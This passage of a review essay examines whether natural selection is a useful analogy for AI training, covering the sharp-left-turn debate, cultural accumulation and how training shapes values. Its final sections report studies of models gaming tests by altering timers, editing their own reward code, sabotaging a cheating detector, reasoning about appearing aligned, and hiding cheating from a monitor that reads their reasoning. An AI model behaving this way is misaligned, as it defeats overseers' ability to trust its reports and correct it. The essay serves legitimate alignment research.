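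as much as the newest. Perfect reuse would add about 11 per cent. If computation only doubled each time, reuse would double what the newest model had, which is useful but nothing like what Pope thinks culture did for humans.

### Checking the factor of 100,000

Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives roughly 1.26 billion updates per generation. He also assumes that people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn through culture, which leaves about 126,000 updates for each step of selection.

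The arithmetic is right, but all the inputs are guesses, including the two updates per second. Pope also has to assume that one brain update stores at least as much useful information as one generation of selection. If each brain update stores one bit, culture adds 126,000 bits per generation. That is 126,000 times as much as selection adds if selection is limited to one bit per generation, but only about 13 times as much if MacKay's figure of 10,000 bits is right.

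The archaeological record is another reason not to rely on the number. Early humans taught each other to make stone hand axes, and the basic design lasted for more than a million years. If any culture that kept one part in 10,000 of its learning advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes, we would expect much more change. Either those toolmakers kept much less of what they learned, or the speed of change also depended on something besides the amount kept.

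### Why did culture take off only in humans?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in October 2023 that animals had many ways to pass on information without genes long before human culture. Young animals imitate their parents, inherit useful microbes and respond to hormones in the womb, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on learned information brings such large gains, and evolution has produced so many ways to do it, why did other species miss out on most of those gains?

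Kulveit gave the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. About 10 per cent of neurons in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex behave this way. He thinks they could carry a great deal of information from parent to child. But monkeys with mirror neurons seldom copy unfamiliar actions, so these neurons are weak evidence that monkeys have an effective way of passing on skills.

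Pope answered that the other channels were saturated. They give each generation a roughly constant advantage over what its genes alone would provide, whereas human culture lets the advantage keep growing. A simple model, which neither of them uses, shows how large that difference can be. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the knowledge it inherits and adds an amount *a* of its own:

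$$K_{t+1}=rK_t+a$$

If *r* is below 1, knowledge levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*).

| Share of inherited knowledge kept | Where knowledge levels off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 generations' worth of discoveries |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | It never levels off |

On this model, a gradual improvement in teaching or memory has little effect for a long time and then an enormous one. Pope could therefore be right that no individual brain had to improve suddenly. But under the same model, a species can pass on quite a lot and still be far from a takeoff. The model also doesn't explain what raised *r* in humans.

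Kulveit suspects that humans may have crossed the threshold through a new kind of communication, such as symbolic language. He compares this to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more. If a small invention like this was enough, AI systems might stumble on one too. If the volume of accumulated learning mattered instead, as Pope thinks, AI training is already past that point.

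Evidence from modern people can't easily settle whether an unusual ability to learn from others caused the takeoff. Human children learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but selection has been adapting people to life with culture for roughly 10,000 generations, so this ability may instead be a result of the takeoff. Kulveit draws an analogy with dogs. Chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but nobody thinks dogs came about because the ancestors of chihuahuas were unusually loyal.

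Pope later said that his explanation allows for other causes, since he claims only that the large unused capacity of brains was necessary for the acceleration, not that it was sufficient. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but Kulveit pointed out that it makes the lesson for AI less clear. If the other cause could have been almost anything, we cannot be sure that AI development already has it.

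### How much evidence does one case provide?

Pope's title says that evolution provides no evidence for sharp turns, and he defended the word "no" in a long reply to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. If general features of learning systems make sharp turns likely, we would expect humans to have had one. But Pope thinks we should expect this just as confidently without those features, because of the peculiar way evolution discarded what brains learned. If the human sharp turn was equally likely either way, it should not change anyone's mind about whether those features make sharp turns likely.

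The reasoning is valid if we are certain of his explanation. Imagine someone who gives a 20 per cent chance to the existence of general features that cause sharp turns. Let *x* be the chance that humans would have had their turn without such features. After taking the human case into account, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8x}$$

If *x* = 1, as Pope believes, the probability stays at 20 per cent. If *x* = 0.5, it rises to 33 per cent. We know so little about the origins of culture that a value very close to 1 would be hard to justify, so the human case seems to be weak evidence rather than none. Only a very low *x* would make it strong evidence, and Pope has at least given a good reason not to choose one.

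Mowshowitz argued that human history is relevant because, if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, people would surely be less worried about sudden gains in AI, so the actual history should make them somewhat more worried. Pope replied that he finds such a slow history almost impossible, and that it would contradict nearly all of his models of how learning systems gain abilities. His reply is consistent with his choice of *x*, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to make the same choice.

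### AIs that improve their own training data

Pope does not rule out fast progress and describes two ways it could happen. AIs might do much of the research on AI, or they might seek out training data that teaches them useful new skills. In the second case, an AI might get better at bioengineering by repeatedly running quick experiments and training on the results.

Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble what people did. Parents and teachers prepare material for children, who grow up and prepare better material. Pope accepts a moderate resemblance for training data and a low one for AI research, but thinks counting resemblances is the wrong method. In his view, human culture led to explosive gains because it released a learning capacity that evolution had been wasting on an enormous scale. An AI that curates its own data has no such unused capacity to release, and it still has to gather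 new observations before it can master a new field.

The strongest objection to this reply is that AI systems do lose some of what they learn. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window and checking whether the model had retained it. When a released model's weights are frozen, anything it works out in one conversation is missing from the next unless someone has saved it. In January 2025, Byrnes noted that one company, Character.ai, claimed to serve 20,000 queries per second, or about 1.7 billion a day.

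Most of those chats probably contained little worth keeping. But a model that solves difficult engineering problems all day also loses its insights, which might be valuable to the next copy. The size of the reserve therefore depends on how much models discover during use that is worth keeping, and this is likely to increase as people give them harder work. Pope's estimate of training runs does not include these discoveries.

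A commenter raised a related possibility about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each chain is a kind of inner process that disappears once the model has answered. Pope had suggested looking for any part of a system that updates itself about a billion times as often as its outer loop does. A chain of 10,000 tokens falls short of that by a factor of 100,000. Another commenter added that training, unlike selection, can use what happens along the way, and that the model starts its next chain with all its weights intact. Long chains of thought therefore resemble animal lives only in that most of their contents are lost.

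### What inherited learning does to speed

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically compares selection with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents learned. Suppose, for example, that birds can nest in a valley or on a hillside. Only the valley nests succeed in dry years, and only the hillside nests succeed in wet years. A line of birds grows fastest in the long run if the share that nests in the valley equals the chance of a dry year.

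Then the climate changes, and the chance of a dry year rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One bird in 10,000 belongs to a line that already nests in the valley 60 per cent of the time, while the rest still nest there 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the whole population loses by nesting in the wrong proportions, and how long the population takes to eliminate 99 per cent of that loss.

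With selection alone, neither line changes its habits, and the better adapted line has to replace the other. Its advantage in growth, which Lo and Zhao write as Δ, is

$$\Delta=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx0.081$$

per generation. The loss eventually declines at a rate of 2Δ, or 0.16, but a line that starts with one bird in 10,000 first needs about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations, to become common.

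In the Lamarckian version, the poorly adapted birds also learn, and pass on what they learn. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its habits and the best ones, so after *t* generations a share (1 − λ)<sup>*t*</sup> of the gap remains. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it declines at the rate

$$-2\ln(1-\lambda)$$

which is 0.21 when λ = 0.1. Δ does not appear in this formula. As the learners catch up, the two lines become alike, and selection has less and less to choose between.

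| What changes the population | Long-run rate | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 0.16 | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning, with λ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 22 |
| The same, with each generation also trying one new variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The long-run rates in the first two rows are similar. Inherited learning gets so far ahead mainly because it does not depend on a rare line spreading first. It would work even if no bird had started with the right habits, whereas selection without mutation would then produce no improvement.

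Inherited learning can also be slower than selection. With λ = 0.01, learning alone would take about 230 generations, and selection would help little because the advantage of the adapted line would fade before that line became common. Under Lo and Zhao's condition, λ must exceed 0.078 in this example for learning to have the higher long-run rate.

The third row describes what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution. Before learning, each generation tries a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half. With ten variants to choose from, the time falls only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because even the best variant cannot close more than half the gap. In this model, more search always helps, but the gain is limited unless a single attempt can reach the goal.

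Lo and Zhao leave out mutation and sexual reproduction, and assume that the environment changes only once. They also assume that learning always moves behaviour towards a fixed goal and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each time, so progress slows as the population approaches the goal. The model can therefore show how inheritance speeds up adaptation to a known change, but it cannot produce an open-ended rise like that of human technology. It also doesn't support a factor as large as 100,000, since inherited learning in the example is between six and seven times as fast as selection.

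For AI, the change from the first row to the second has largely happened within individual training runs, because each update inherits everything in the weights. It has happened much less from one released model to the next.

### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects something like a sharp left turn. His reason is that people learn autonomously. In his reply to Pope, he wrote that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also improved without human examples and became superhuman within days. Language models in 2023 had no comparable way to learn, but Byrnes thought that someone would eventually develop one, and that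 the result might be a fast takeoff across many fields at once.

Another commenter doubted that autonomous learning was special. Developers could already build crude versions, for example by having a model practise proving theorems, but training on ordinary text gave them more for the same computation. The commenter expected autonomous methods to improve gradually, as other methods had, and guessed that they might need 5 to 100 times as much computation as supervised learning. A large jump would require a large and sudden improvement in the algorithm, and the commenter saw no particular reason to expect one.

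Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine spending a week looking for a good new experiment in AI. The commenter could read random papers for exactly one second per word, or could follow promising threads, reread difficult passages and stop to think. The second way is obviously better for a person. The commenter agreed, but replied that this doesn't make it the better way to spend computation on current AIs. The commenter seems right about the methods of the time. Byrnes's example still shows that much better methods are possible, but it doesn't show how suddenly they will arrive.

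#### Telling good work from bad

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope explained what autonomous learning requires. A model produces many answers, and some process scores them. The developer keeps the best answers, trains the model on them and repeats the cycle. This works as long as the scores reflect quality. Chess games can be scored perfectly because the rules determine who won, and a program can check a formal proof. For most scientific theories or engineering designs, no quick and reliable test exists, so the scores eventually stop tracking quality and the gains end.

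In Lo and Zhao's model, if the evaluator has the wrong goal, the measured score improves just as fast as it would with the right one, but the system settles on behaviour that is worse than the best possible. They give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of agents that modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. A rising score can therefore look like a jump in ability when ability has barely improved.

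The time that physical experiments take is another limit. A third commenter imagined an AI that takes an hour to choose an AI experiment and has a 75 per cent chance of choosing well, and a person who takes a week and has a 50 per cent chance. If the experiment then runs for three weeks, the AI succeeds only about twice as often per day, even though it does 40 to 80 hours' worth of work in one hour. This limit matters less in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking.

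#### The 2025 review

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), Byrnes attributes human progress to three things that work together: people generate ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them without a fixed limit. For example, a scientific community deletes a discredited theory from its textbooks, and the next generation learns from the improved version. He argued that the language models released by then did not do this to any significant degree, and that they could accumulate ideas only within one input or during training that remained partly tied to existing human knowledge.

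Byrnes still compares training to a lifetime, but he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who represents AI programmers. Ev built humans 100,000 years ago and then left them alone. When she returns, she finds people with roughly the brains she designed, living in a world she could not have foreseen. The analogy preserves Soares's worry without treating natural selection as gradient descent. It also answers part of Pope's argument, because the change continued after culture began. Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

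*A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) tries to reconcile Byrnes with Pope by treating Ev's absence as a kind of slack. Pope looked for one kind of slack, discarded learning, and found little of it in AI training. Byrnes worries about another kind, how long a system can keep learning without supervision, which developers could create by leaving a capable system to work alone. This describes the disagreement fairly, though it makes the danger depend on developers' decisions as well as on how learning works.

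In the comments, a reader argued that progress should be gradual because adding computation improves models so little. The reader cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling a model's accuracy would take about a million times as much computation. Byrnes replied that people today have about the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, yet humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He considers autonomous learning a route to greater ability distinct from both scaling and AI research done by AIs.

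He expects a less abrupt change than the name "sharp left turn" suggests. He thinks it could come from a single training run with a better algorithm, but that a more gradual change is more likely, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Fast progress alone would not show that Soares was right, because his conjecture is about where the gains come from. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad through more training with a better method, and people built the automated search that found DiscoRL's learning rule, so both gains came from the outer loop.

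The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer. Its agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful ones for later generations. Its designers reported that its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent without any further training of the language model inside it. But people designed the cycle and supplied the test, and the agents improved the tools around the model rather than the model itself. Byrnes would probably class this as AI doing AI research. Lo and Zhao also mention AIDE², a 2026 research agent that similarly modifies its own code over and over.

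They open with a more striking case from September 2026, when OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. This took about 88 hours, and they spent another 17 writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The 88 hours amount to about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single agent working nonstop.

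If OpenAI's account is accurate, these agents generated ideas, selected among them and accumulated the results, the three things Byrnes said released models lacked in early 2025. They did this in mathematics, where Pope would expect it to work first because Lean can check a finished proof. It is less clear whether the agents became better mathematicians, since what they found out about one problem may not help them with the next. Some of the achievement must also come from the models' training and the large number of agents.

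None of these cases clearly shows an inner process outpacing the training that produced it, but they weaken the claim that AI systems cannot build on their own discoveries. To separate the possible causes, researchers could fix the original model, the surrounding code and the computing budget, then let a group of agents work for a month and keep any notes or changes it made. They would then give new problems to that group and to a fresh group without those notes or changes. If the experienced group did much better, and its lead kept growing each month in fields without an automatic checker, the agents would have the kind of learning that Byrnes is waiting for. If the lead soon levelled off, they would be more like the species in Pope's account, whose young get a head start that never grows.

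## Checking arguments about the values that training produces

The argument about values starts from the fact that selection favoured fitness but produced people who want sweet food, sex and friends. The careful version concludes only that a network that scores well doesn't necessarily want whatever the score measures. Soares and Yudkowsky go further, expecting the mismatch to be large and hard to foresee, and to be fatal once an AI is powerful enough.

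Much of the recent debate responds to Soares (2023), *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects powerful AIs to act as if they care about outcomes, because people want systems that can reach a narrow goal, such as a cure for cancer, over a long time and despite many surprises. But he thinks they will end up wanting an odd and very particular set of "correlates of the training signal" (things that tended to accompany success during training), rather than what developers ask for or train for. He gives the example that people like ice cream frozen but not melted, although selection could in principle have produced people who like whatever they believe will spread their genes.

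Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which adds the example of sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food. When people learned enough chemistry, they used it to get the sweetness without the energy, so becoming more capable did not bring them back to what selection had favoured. This point about capability is the strongest part of the argument, because it could apply even to an AI that behaved perfectly throughout training.

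Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes what people would be like if they cared only about fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and would then kill herself. Hardly anyone lives like this, so selection did not make fitness our only goal.

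### Ice cream under both pairings

If we treat evolution as a training process, a person in an ice cream shop is like a trained model in a new situation. The person still wants sugar and fat, which once correlated with fitness, much as the maze agent might still head for anything red.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected, in the discussion below *AI as a science*, that evolution grows "hyperparameters for minds" rather than minds. We eat ice cream, get a reward, and therefore like it. A standard rule from reinforcement learning shows what this means. Suppose that a child who is offered ice cream eats it with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>), where *w* is a single synapse strength. After the child eats some, the rule changes *w* to

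$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, r\,(1-p)$$

where *r* is the reward and η is the learning rate. If *w* starts at 0 and η is 1, the child initially eats ice cream half the time. A pleasant taste, with *r* = 1, raises *w* to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. A nasty taste, with *r* = −1, lowers the probability to 38 per cent. A child who never tries ice cream doesn't change at all. The history of the species enters this calculation only through *r* and the learning rule.

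1a3orn concludes that misalignment looks much less likely when we describe the process this way. In evolution-as-engineering, the child's training worked as the reward function specified, so the example is not evidence that learners diverge from what they are rewarded for.

However, the detail about melting suggests that wants can be hard to predict even from a known reward. Melted ice cream has the same sugar and fat as frozen ice cream and tastes sweeter, because cold dulls sweetness. Someone who knew only that the brain rewards sugar and fat would probably have guessed that people prefer it melted. Texture and temperature must matter too, and a developer whose reward function has many terms could be just as surprised by how those terms combine.

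Pope has criticised another part of the story, the move from training to a new situation. People alive today formed their tastes among today's foods, not on the savannah. Similarly, if a developer trains one maze agent with red doors and another with blue doors, the two may behave differently, but neither has failed to generalise. This is a good objection to treating a modern person as a model trained in the Pleistocene and deployed today. But it doesn't help whoever designs the drives, because the drives stayed much the same while the food changed.

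### Correcting what developers can see

Pope also argues, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution had no chance to prevent a taste for ice cream. Ice cream did not exist in the Pleistocene, so nobody left fewer descendants by liking it. A developer who sees a model pursuing the wrong thing can penalise that behaviour and continue training. This only requires changing the sign of *r* in the equation above.

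The developer first has to notice the behaviour, and the situation that reveals it has to come up before the behaviour can do serious harm. Soares doubts that this is possible in the most important cases. Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator, and tests him by making him mock dictator of his town. Bob may behave well because his neighbours can still beat him up. Soares points out that during the trial Bob never had anything like the option of ordering a real army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, an AI that could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else would have options it never had in training.

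Pope's argument works for any temptation that developers can reproduce in a test, but Soares is worried about the ones they can't. Sucralose illustrates his worry better than ice cream does. A developer can offer a system ice cream and penalise the system for liking it, but can't easily test how it will use a technology that it hasn't invented yet.

### What Ev failed to foresee

In his reply to 1a3orn, Byrnes accepted the pairing with a human lifetime but argued that unexpected wants would appear anyway. He introduced Ev, an imaginary designer who wants humans to have high fitness. She gives them a capable learning algorithm, an aversion to injury, and a detector for sweet food whose reward depends on hunger. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

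When Ev looks again, some people avoid walking under ladders and worry about the position of Jupiter. The drive she gave people to explore their surroundings now keeps them indoors playing video games. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how she designed their attention. The drugs seem the most worrying case for AI, since a system that could edit itself might remove a drive that its developers were relying on. Byrnes admits that, with hindsight, we can say Ev should have foreseen some of this.

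The example shows that sensible drives can lead to wants that their designer didn't expect. But Ev is so surprised partly because she was away for so long. A designer who had kept watching could have reacted to the first soft drink. Byrnes expects that AIs will eventually act on their own and invent technology without detailed human approval, so his argument relies on that forecast as well as on how people learn.

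It also leaves open how much harm the unexpected wants would do. Carlsmith reviews a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He wants people to control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use the AIs' labour safely. An AI with a peculiar fondness for prime numbers might easily meet that standard, while one with a very human desire for power might not. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the AI would do to satisfy its strange wants before it can show that they would lead to disaster.

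### Is fitness a target at all?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala questions whether selection had a goal that people could have failed to adopt. Selection favours particular traits, often opposite ones at different times. For example, some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote. This helps them when their neighbours are vulnerable to the toxin, but it wastes energy when the neighbours are immune, and selection then favours bacteria that make neither. Sotala compares this to rewarding a program for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again, whereas AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was always rewarded for winning.

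If he is right, people fail to pursue fitness partly because selection never consistently trained anyone to pursue it. He adds that developers can train an AI towards one explicit goal from the start, so we should expect the AI to pursue that goal more reliably than people pursue fitness.

One commenter replied that the role of fitness stays constant. Whether light or dark moths become more common in a place depends on which survive and reproduce better there. The formula for a variant's new share of the population always includes the variant's fitness but not its colour. The commenter also thought that Go was a poor contrast, because the moves that win depend on the opponent, much as the traits that help an animal survive depend on its surroundings.

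Another commenter argued that evolution could not have selected for fitness more purely. Selection favours long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones. In both, it also favours the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short", which some animals follow. A long enough list of such rules would amount to pursuing fitness. Animals don't have the complete list because it would take too many resources, and a dragonfly's brain is too small even for the idea of fitness. The commenter expects reinforcement learning to have the same problem, producing the simplest thing that matches human values on the training data.

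The replies seem right that reproduction is the constant criterion. But no one's brain ever received this criterion as a signal, whereas AlphaGo's wins and losses directly changed its weights. Sotala's point about what the learner receives therefore still holds, even if his title overstates it.

#### How far have people strayed?

Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument, that drives can have very different consequences when circumstances change. He objects to a strong form, that human history shows a trained system's behaviour will become almost unrecognisable. We can read *Gilgamesh* and understand what the characters want, and ancient people who heard about doctors wiping out a disease would probably have cheered.

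His first critic thinks the weak form is all the argument needs. Some drives, such as blinking, specify the behaviour they produce, but curiosity and the fear of death do not. For most of history people could not eradicate any disease, and then they eradicated smallpox within a few decades without acquiring a new drive. Likewise, an AI might have wanted to make tiny metal squiggles all along and pleased people only while they could switch it off, so its behaviour could change completely without any change in what it wanted.

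This is a good answer to the idea that stable drives make behaviour safe. Sotala's comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because he compares modern people with ancient people. To judge them by selection's criterion, we would have to ask whether either group wanted descendants above all else.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people come fairly close to valuing what selection favours. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people care about friendship, love and children, and perhaps about passing on some traits, but not about genes. The essay replies that passing on traits is exactly what selection favours. An animal could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell, but they would not increase its fitness. The essay adds that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and that the human population has grown enormously.

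The distinction between traits and molecules is correct, but it doesn't explain why sperm banks have to pay donors. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would gladly pay to donate. As one commenter put it, people do far better than chance at reproducing but far worse than they could, so whether to call them misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution made bacteria and trees as well as humans, and that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life. A tree has no plans that could conflict with fitness. Humans are the only example we have of a species that can understand what fitness is.

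### Does the analogy predict anything?

1a3orn asked whether the comparison with evolution has any predictive power apart from predicting doom. It doesn't help anyone to choose between Adam and a variant of Adam, for example. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, answered with a list of parallels, including these:

| In machine learning | In evolution |
|---|---|
| A model can fit its training set and fail elsewhere | A species can fit its niche and do badly elsewhere |
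| A network trained on task A and then on task B often loses what it needed for A | A species that changes environment often loses structures that it no longer uses |
| A learning rate can be too high or too low | So can a mutation rate |
| Inputs exist that fool most models | Chemicals exist that poison most organisms |
| Training against such inputs makes a model more robust but usually worse overall | Resistant bacteria lose to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics |

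1a3orn replied that people can fit almost any comparison to facts they already know, and that a useful one should predict something new. Some of the parallels also seemed to fail in detail. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and 1a3orn knew of nothing similar in evolution. Kwa answered that someone clever could have predicted this. He reasoned that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per DNA letter, so learning rates should fall as a model becomes more complex. But this explanation also came after the fact, and Kwa wasn't sure it would apply if the model did not become more complex.

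1a3orn preferred the brain to evolution as a source of predictions. The brain inspired convolutional networks, and the hippocampus is a counterpart to experience replay, in which an agent trains again on stored memories. Evolution has contributed as much in at least one case, though 1a3orn could think of none. The outer loop that trained the Capture the Flag agents copied the settings of the more successful agents and varied them. Still, an analogy can inspire a useful method without being a reliable guide to the values that training produces.

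Oliver Sourbut, who wrote one of the derivations that link selection to gradient descent, takes a position between the two. He thinks specific evidence about networks quickly makes the analogy redundant for specific conclusions, such as how a particular method generalises. But we can't always get that evidence in advance, and he considers natural selection one good starting point for broad claims.

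Another defender of Soares argued that humans are the only known agents with human-level ability, and that natural selection is the only process known to have produced them. But every human also went through a lifetime of learning, so we can't tell from this argument whether to compare training with natural selection or with lifetime learning.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using evolution to predict AI with using past wars to predict a war's death toll. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable basis for a guess about the next war. It would be absurd to rely on that pattern for a war already in progress, when even poor estimates of the actual casualties are better evidence. The essay argues that direct evidence about AI is now likewise better than the analogy with evolution. This is convincing for systems like existing ones, and the experiments below provide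 such evidence. Direct evidence covers less of the question when an AI has options that nobody can test.

### What trained models pursue

Such experiments have to measure a model's behaviour, because what it can say is weak evidence of its values. Soares argues that a model's skill at answering moral questions shows only that it can predict what people want to hear. Turner asked in the comments how anyone knows that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't also have them. Neither view is of much use until it implies some difference in behaviour.

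Suppose developers want working code and reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training might give the agent the goal of writing working code, passing tests, or getting the reward itself, and these goals lead to different behaviour when it has a chance to cheat.

| What the agent wants | If it can tamper with the tests | If it can rewrite the record of its reward |
|---|---|---|
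| Working code (the intended goal) | Leaves them alone | Leaves it alone |
| Passed tests (a correlate) | Tampers with them | Leaves it alone |
| Reward | Tampers with them | Rewrites it |

#### A correlate in a video game

The classic demonstration of a learned correlate, from 2022, used a small agent in CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, as Soares would expect. But putting the coin in a random place in only about 2 per cent of the training levels made this mistake much less common, which favours Pope's view that developers can correct mistakes they can reproduce.

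#### Scores against intentions

In June 2025, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent). In the first set, the model had access to METR's scoring method. In one task, it was supposed to make a program faster but changed the timer instead. When METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times.

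This favours Soares over anyone who expects a model to adopt the intentions it understands. It does not show that o3 wanted reward, because a model that wanted high scores would have done the same. The large difference between the two sets suggests that o3's behaviour depends heavily on how visible the scoring is.

#### Reward as the goal

Two experiments at Anthropic are more directly relevant to the last column of the table. In 2024, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, the first by flattering the user. They then let it edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training can therefore produce a desire for reward, or at least behaviour that looks like one, but this was rare even in conditions designed to produce it.

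In the other, published in March 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One invented bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it went on to exploit the rest too, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases. This supports the possibility that a model will pursue whatever it believes its graders like. Since the researchers set out to create that goal, we can't use the result to estimate how often it appears by accident.

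#### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment with a less expected result. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned.

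Training did not reward sabotage, so this is good evidence for Soares's claim that training can produce surprising wants. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. The same rewards had different effects depending on how the model interpreted cheating, presumably because of associations it had learned in pretraining. Natural selection has no counterpart to this remedy, since nobody could tell early humans how to interpret the taste of sweet food.

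#### Do corrections work?

Pope's argument relies on developers being able to correct what they see, and an OpenAI experiment from March 2025 showed a limit to this. A second model read the written reasoning of an agent in training and caught 95 per cent of its cheating, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating. After enough training, the agent still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning, so developers lost the evidence they would need for the next correction.

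A more encouraging result came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against deceiving people before it acted. In tests that gave it opportunities for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The tests included situations unlike those used in training, so the result favours the view that training can instil something close to the intended goal. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model suspecting that it was being tested, much as Bob behaves well in front of his neighbours.
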